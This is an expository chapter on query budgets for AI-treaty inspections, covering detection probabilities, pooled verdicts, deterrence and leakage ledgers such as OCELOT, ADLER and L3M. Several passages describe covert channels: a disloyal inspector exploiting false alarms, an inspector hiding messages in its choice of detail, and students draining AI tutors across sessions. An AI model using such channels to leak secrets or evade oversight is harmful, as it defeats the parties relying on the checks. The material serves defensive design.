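A query budget limits how many verdicts the treaty partner receives without making each one less reliable, as adding noise would. To set the budget sensibly, the parties have to work out how many checks it takes to catch a violation, how much the verdicts reveal, and how likely detection must be to deter cheating.

### How many checks it takes

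Suppose a fraction p of the developer's computing jobs break the treaty, and the inspector examines the record of one job at random. The chance that this job complies is 1 − p. If the inspector examines n jobs chosen independently, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When 1% of jobs break the rule, 300 checks find at least one violation 95% of the time, as in the earlier example of destroyed records. When only 0.1% do, the same detection rate takes about 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of jobs that break the rule.

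| Share of jobs that break the rule | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The total number of records hardly affects how many checks are needed. Three hundred checks work about as well on ten thousand records as on ten million, if the same share of records break the rule.

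The formula assumes that the records are complete, that the developer can't predict which ones the inspector will choose, and that every check is reliable. If each check recognises only 80% of the violations it examines, 95% detection takes 373 checks instead of 299. If the developer has prepared a trick that fools every check, more checks won't improve detection.

### One verdict for many checks

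The inspector's chance of finding a violation depends on the number of checks, while the number of possible answers limits how much the partner can learn about anything else. The inspector can therefore run 300 checks and release one pooled verdict, "pass" if every check passed and "fail" otherwise.

| What the partner receives from 300 checks | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|
| One pooled verdict | 1 |
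| The number of failures | 8.2 |
| Separate verdicts, with at most three failures | 22.1 |
| Separate verdicts, any mixture | 300 |

The figure of 22.1 bits comes from counting transcripts, as before. There are 4,500,251 ways for at most three of the 300 checks to fail. All four options catch a violation equally often, so the pooled verdict achieves the same detection with a tiny fraction of the leakage. The difference in leakage grows with the number of checks. Cankaya expects a treaty system to screen millions of workloads a day even with sparse sampling, and separate verdicts on all of them could release millions of bits.

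Pooling doesn't protect the developer if the partner can keep regrouping the same jobs. After a "fail", the partner could find one offending job among 300 with nine more verdicts by repeatedly halving the batch. The budget therefore has to count every verdict released, including those on batches the inspector has already examined.

False alarms accumulate when checks are pooled. Suppose each check wrongly reports a violation once in 1,000 times. The chance that at least one of 300 checks does so is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, so a compliant developer would fail more than a quarter of its inspections. Reducing that to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 30,000 for each check.

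The inspector could instead report "fail" only when at least two checks fail. That reduces false alarms to 3.7% of batches, but if 1% of jobs break the rule, the chance of finding two real violations is only 80%. Running 473 checks restores that chance to 95%, with false alarms in about 8% of batches. Requiring two failures would be useless against a single serious violation, since one failed check would never trigger a "fail".

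A better remedy is to have a second program re-examine each failure before anything leaves the sealed environment. If each program raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and their mistakes are independent, both will raise one about once in a million checks, or in 0.03% of batches. The second program will also dismiss some real violations, so more checks are needed. If both programs misread the same log format, the second check doesn't help.

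### Staged disclosure

Even a correct "fail" doesn't tell the partner what went wrong. Staged disclosure addresses this by releasing more detail only after a failure:

1. The inspector releases a pooled verdict. If it is "pass", the session ends.
2. If it is "fail", the inspector releases the number of one offending record.
3. Investigators from a neutral body read that record and report either a technical error or a violation.

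The partner can receive 601 different results, either a "pass" or one of two conclusions about one of 300 records. The result can therefore leak at most 9.2 bits, even though the partner learns which record caused the problem and whether the problem was real.

Cankaya proposes a similar escalation because a failed check doesn't reveal its cause, which may be cheating, a cosmic ray that changed a digit in memory, or a mistake in the inspector's software. If the partner accepts malfunction as an excuse too readily, it won't deter cheating, but if it treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on an investigation that always attributes the failure to either error or malice. The proposal doesn't specify how such an investigation would work, which is the hardest part.

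Staged disclosure recovers most of what pooling gives up, but only if false alarms are rare. With weekly inspections and a 26% false-alarm rate, an honest developer would have to open a record to investigators about 13 times a year. With the second program, it would have to do so about once in 64 years. Staged disclosure also gives a disloyal inspector a reason to raise false alarms, since each one exposes a record of its choice to more people. The parties should therefore require independently built inspectors to agree before a case moves to the next stage.

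### How much detection deters a cheat

An inspection doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of being caught is enough to prevent most of them. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) study parties who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught, an attitude the paper describes as common in business, politics and diplomacy. Their protocols guarantee that the honest side detects any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. With a factor of one half, up to half of all attempts may go undetected, and a party that cheats undetected may learn the other side's secrets.

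Protection is much more efficient when a protocol doesn't have to catch cheating with certainty. In one such protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one at random to check them. Someone who corrupts one of three copies escapes detection a third of the time. The protocol also splits each input into random pieces to guard against cheating over the inputs. With three copies and three pieces, the deterrence factor is one half, and with ten of each it is about 90%.

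Cankaya applies this idea to AI treaties as a simple condition. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion from breaking the treaty and would face a penalty of $5 billion if caught. To deter the developer, the chance of detection has to exceed 40%. If the violation affects 1% of jobs, 51 checks are enough. If the penalty were only $2.1 billion, deterrence would take 303 checks. If the penalty were no larger than the gain, no number of checks would be enough.

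These figures assume that a developer caught cheating keeps what it gained. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger form of security, in which a cheat who is caught learns nothing. The equivalent in a treaty would be forcing the developer to destroy the forbidden model. The developer would then incur the penalty and lose the gain, so the probability of detection would only have to exceed 2/7, or about 29%, which takes 34 checks. But nobody can be sure that the developer has destroyed every copy.

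False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish honest developers. With 300 checks and no second program, a compliant developer fails 26% of the time and a cheating developer fails 96% of the time. If every "fail" brought the $5 billion penalty, the compliant developer would pay $1.3 billion on average and the cheating developer $4.8 billion. Cheating would therefore add only $3.5 billion to the expected penalty.

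The developer can also choose how much to cheat. If it could obtain the same $2 billion by breaking the rule in 0.1% of its jobs, 51 checks would find a violation only 5% of the time. Monthly inspections would raise the chance of detection to 46% over a year, which is again enough to deter. The necessary number of checks therefore depends on the smallest violation worth committing. Cankaya's list of open questions for the field includes how large a hidden training run would have to be to matter.

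The penalty also has to be credible. In the basic covert model, an honest party who detects cheating can't prove it to anyone else, such as a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish as proof. An inspector's signed verdict could serve the same purpose, but a signature proves only that the inspector reached that verdict, so other states would still have to trust the inspector's judgement. They would also have to be willing to punish a powerful state, which no certificate can ensure.

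### A worked budget

The parties can combine these considerations in one sum. Let c be the chance that the developer cheats, D the chance of detection, H the harm from a missed violation, and h the harm from each leaked bit. If each of R recipients gets b bits in each of S sessions, the expected cost is

c × (1 − D) × H + h × b × S × R + the cost of the checks.

Deterrence affects c, which should fall as detection and the penalty rise. R is the number of recipients who get different verdicts, because several recipients of the same verdict learn no more together than one would alone.

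Suppose there is one session and one recipient, c is 1%, and a missed violation would do $10 billion of harm. Without an inspection, the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that a violation affects 1% of jobs, each leaked bit costs $100,000, each check costs $1,000, and a second program makes false alarms rare enough to ignore.

If the inspector releases a separate verdict for each check, another check is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from missed violations by more than $101,000. The best number is 229 checks, which leaves a 10% chance of missing a violation. The average total cost is then $33.1 million: $10 million from missed violations, $22.9 million from leaks and $0.2 million from the checks themselves.

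If the inspector releases one pooled verdict, each additional check costs only $1,000. The best number of checks is then 688, with a 0.1% chance of missing a violation and a total cost of $0.9 million. The table shows how these results change when one input changes.

| Input changed | Separate verdicts: best number of checks and total cost | One pooled verdict: best number of checks and total cost |
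|---|---|---|
| None | 229, $33.1 million | 688, $0.9 million |
| A leaked bit costs $10,000 | 449, $6.0 million | 688, $0.8 million |
| A leaked bit costs $40 million | 0, $100 million | 688, $40.8 million |
| A violation affects 0.1% of jobs | 0, $100 million | 4,603, $5.7 million |
| The chance of cheating is 0.1% | 0, $10 million | 459, $0.7 million |

Pooling gives the better result in every row. With separate verdicts, the best choice in three of the five cases is not to inspect, because even the first check would cost more than it saved. The $40 million figure comes from the earlier example, where it was the value of one bit about the training recipe. A pooled inspection would be worthwhile even at that price, although a well-written question should leak far less about the recipe.

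The number of sessions and recipients matters as much as the number of checks. Twelve monthly pooled verdicts would cost $1.2 million in leakage. If five partners each chose their own batches and received their own verdicts, the leakage would cost $6 million. The partners could avoid the increase by agreeing on one batch a month and sharing the verdict.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it puts the same price on every bit, when a few bits can be worth millions or almost nothing. A developer should therefore use the highest plausible price for the questions it has agreed to answer. The harm from a missed violation and the chance of cheating are even harder to estimate. But the case for pooling doesn't depend on precise figures, because pooling reduces leakage without reducing the number of checks.

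The sum also treats the two sides' losses as interchangeable, but the developer bears most of the harm from leaks, the partner and the public bear most of the harm from missed violations, and either side can refuse the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off.

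Suppose the developer's government will tolerate at most 20 bits of leakage a year. A single session of 51 separate verdicts could exceed this limit, but twelve pooled verdicts would not. Pooling can therefore allow an agreement that separate verdicts would rule out. It can't remove the whole dilemma, because counting verdicts doesn't capture what the partner may learn from visiting the site, installing equipment and monitoring the building.

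### Enforcing a budget by counting

The simplest way to enforce a query budget is to count the queries. In Agentic Witnessing, the inspector keeps the count because both parties have examined its program. The requesting party signs each query and its number, and the inspected party signs the number and the verdict, so neither can later dispute how many queries the inspector answered.

Somebody still has to confirm that the program enforces the cap. Rowstron described the cap in a draft of the paper before adding it to the code. When the system inspected its own code at that stage, it reported that the cap was missing. After Rowstron added it, answering the first five broad questions about the system took 39 queries, just under the example cap of 40. That cap was too low for some of the other test audits.

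Counting works well for verdicts from a short list, but gives a very high upper limit on leakage for written messages. Several recent systems instead keep a leakage ledger, which records how much each message might reveal, and block or change messages that would exceed the budget.

### OCELOT

*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a ledger for AI agents that handle personal data, such as an agent that books flights. A program on the user's computer intercepts every outgoing message. A language model then labels the sensitive parts and proposes leaving each one alone, making it less specific, replacing it with a standard phrase, blacking it out or removing it.

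An ordinary program then checks the proposal, looks up how many bits each item counts for, and multiplies the total by one, two or four depending on how much the user trusts the recipient. In an illustrative example, a name counts for 1.2 bits and a date of birth for 1.4. Sending both to an airline that needs them uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. Sending them to a less trusted company would use 5.2 bits, so the program would require a less revealing version or block the message. The program counts unlabelled items at the highest rate, so a manipulated language model can't lower a message's total by leaving out labels.

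In 22,585 runs across five sets of tasks, OCELOT never exceeded its 4-bit budget. Four existing defences that kept no running total exceeded the same limit in 16% to 53% of runs. On the main set of tasks, OCELOT leaked 0.31 bits per task on average and the agent completed 91% of the tasks. With CaMeL, a stricter system that either releases an item in full or withholds it, the average leak was 0.52 bits and the agent completed 62%. Xie and Li built the main set using the same kind of rules as OCELOT. On 200 tasks that people had written and labelled independently, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and the agent completed 85%.

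No budget was exceeded because the program checks the running total before every release. This check guarantees only that the charges add up to no more than the budget. The charges themselves are estimates and may be too low. Xie and Li set them by measuring how well two language models could guess secrets from altered messages. The charges covered the true leakage in 96.6% of cases with those models, but in only 92.1% with two stronger ones. Most of the shortfalls were small, averaging 0.06 bits, but a future model might infer much more from the same messages.

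### A ledger for answers about private documents

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents ADLER, a ledger for a user whose small local model reads a private document and gets help from a large cloud model. In some existing systems, the local model drafts the next few words and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. Yuan and colleagues tested such a system by hiding six-digit codes in documents. The codes never appeared in its answers, but in 5 of 48 sessions the full code reached the cloud in a rejected draft. A ledger that recorded only the final answers would have missed this.

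ADLER sends the cloud only a public version of the request and parts of the answer that the user sees. At each word, the ledger measures in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) how far the private document has shifted the probabilities from those of a public model. When the budget runs out, ADLER continues the answer without using the document.

This guarantee is proven and doesn't depend on guesses about the adversary's ability, but it limits average leakage, which can protect a short secret only weakly. A budget of 4 nats allows the cloud up to a 34% chance of guessing a six-digit code. If the 4 nats instead limited the number of possible outputs, there could be at most 54, and the chance would be at most 54 in a million. A budget of 16 nats guarantees no protection for such a code, which contains only 13.8 nats. Guaranteeing a chance of at most one in 1,000 would take a budget of 0.006 nats.

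Tight budgets also made the system much less useful. On mathematics problems whose numbers were private, ADLER with a small local model answered 83% correctly with no limit, using 72 nats per answer on average. With a budget of 16 nats, it answered 2% correctly. But when the cloud model wrote a program without seeing the numbers and the user's computer ran the program on them, 69% of the answers were correct and the cloud learned nothing about the numbers. An inspection can use the same approach when a rule is precise enough for a program to check.

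### The smaller of what goes in and what comes out

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a software framework for AI agents from Amazon, propose a ledger that counts both what an agent reads and what it sends. An agent can't leak more about a secret than it has read, or more than it has sent out. For each category of private data, the leakage is therefore at most

the smaller of total bytes read and total bytes sent.

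If an agent reads 64 private bytes and then sends two messages of 50 bytes each, it can leak at most 64 bytes. Applying the rule to each message separately would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, more private data than the agent read.

An inspector that reads terabytes of files and releases forty verdicts can leak only as much as those verdicts can carry. If it reads a 256-bit key and writes a 15,600-bit report, the leak is limited only by the key's length, so the report could contain the whole key. The rule is most useful when the inspector doesn't need to read the secret, because an inspector can't leak a secret it hasn't read.

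The result follows simply from information theory, but it applies only if the ledger records every route in and out. Eisenach and colleagues suggest charging data from unlabelled sources to a general private category. Even so, a limit on one secret fails if a copy is in a file with a different label. Messages also need a fixed length, and their number and timing must reveal nothing extra. This ledger is a design that Eisenach and colleagues have not yet built into L3M.

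| Method | What the calculation guarantees | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Counting verdicts | At most 80 bits from forty verdicts with four permitted answers | That nothing else reaches the partner |
| OCELOT | Total charges stay within the budget | That each charge is at least as high as the true leakage |
| ADLER | Average leakage stays within the budget | That timing reveals nothing and the public version is harmless |
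| L3M's proposed ledger | Leakage is at most the smaller of the two totals | That the ledger records every route and every label is right |

Counting works best for one-word verdicts because it needs no model of the adversary. The more elaborate ledgers are better suited to the written explanations that follow a failure.

### Resets and colluding recipients

A budget that resets each session offers little protection against someone who can open another. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, studied this with AI tutors meant to help students without giving them the answers. In simulations, a student asked for one step of a solution per session. When the limit reset each session, the student obtained the final answer about a third of the time, however strict the limit was. When the running total carried over between sessions, tightening the limit from 75% to 25% of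 the steps the student had not yet worked out lowered that rate from 33% to 14%. It also lowered the share of problems that a weak but honest student finished, from 95% to 86%.

The advantage did not appear in tests of two real language models on four-step problems. The permanent ledger and the limit that restarted each session both let through 6% of attempts with one model and 7% with the other, probably because the problems were too short to spread over many sessions. But the ledger worked much better against students who asked for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers. It reduced their success from 58% to 8% with one model and from 100% to 18% with the other.

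The ledger identified these requests by comparing the structure of the solutions instead of the wording of the questions. An inspection ledger could similarly record which secret each answer helps to reveal. Questions about operations, chips and electricity would then all count against the same budget, which limits how much the answers reveal about the size of a training run.

The query budget has to refill at some point, or inspections would eventually stop. The safest rule is to refill it only as fast as the secrets lose their value. A developer that replaces a key can reset the budget for that key immediately, and one that changes its training recipe every year can let a few bits about the recipe leak each year. Personal records stay sensitive for much longer, so their budget should hardly refill.

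Recipients who collude can defeat separate budgets, just as repeated sessions can. Muttineni and colleagues acknowledge that a student with several accounts can bypass their ledger. OCELOT uses one budget for all recipients. In its tests, the chance that recipients who shared what they learned could guess a secret in one try rose from 1.2% with one recipient to 6.8% with four and 11.9% with eight, even though the total charge stayed within the budget. A developer should likewise keep one ledger for all its treaty partners. This is easier than tracking anonymous customers, because every inspection takes place on the developer's premises.

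### When the budget runs out

If the inspector stops working when the partner has used its last query, a cheating developer only has to wait until then. It could also make harmless activity look suspicious so that the partner uses up its queries sooner. The parties should therefore reserve part of the budget for checking the main limit. For example, they could set aside 52 bits a year for a weekly pooled verdict and allow another 20 for questions prompted by intelligence.

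If the partner uses up its extra queries in October, the inspector can keep examining random jobs after it stops answering and include the results in the first pooled verdict of the new year. This leaks nothing in the meantime, but a violation in November would go unreported until January. For a serious breach, the parties could allow one emergency alarm a year, on any day. The alarm adds at most 8.5 bits of leakage, because it can occur on any of 365 days or not at all.

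A partner that has nearly used up its budget can also accept a less detailed answer, much as OCELOT tries less revealing versions of a message before blocking it. The inspector might report only the type of violation instead of naming a file. The parties should agree on the order of these steps in advance, because an inspector free to choose the level of detail could hide a message in that choice.

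The way the ledger deducts bits for answers can leak information. Suppose an inspector deducts one bit from the budget for a "pass" and five for a "fail", and never shows the partner the verdicts on some internal checks. If the budget runs out early, the partner can infer that some of those checks failed. Setting the deduction for each question before the inspector opens the files prevents this, because both sides can then predict exactly when the budget will run out.
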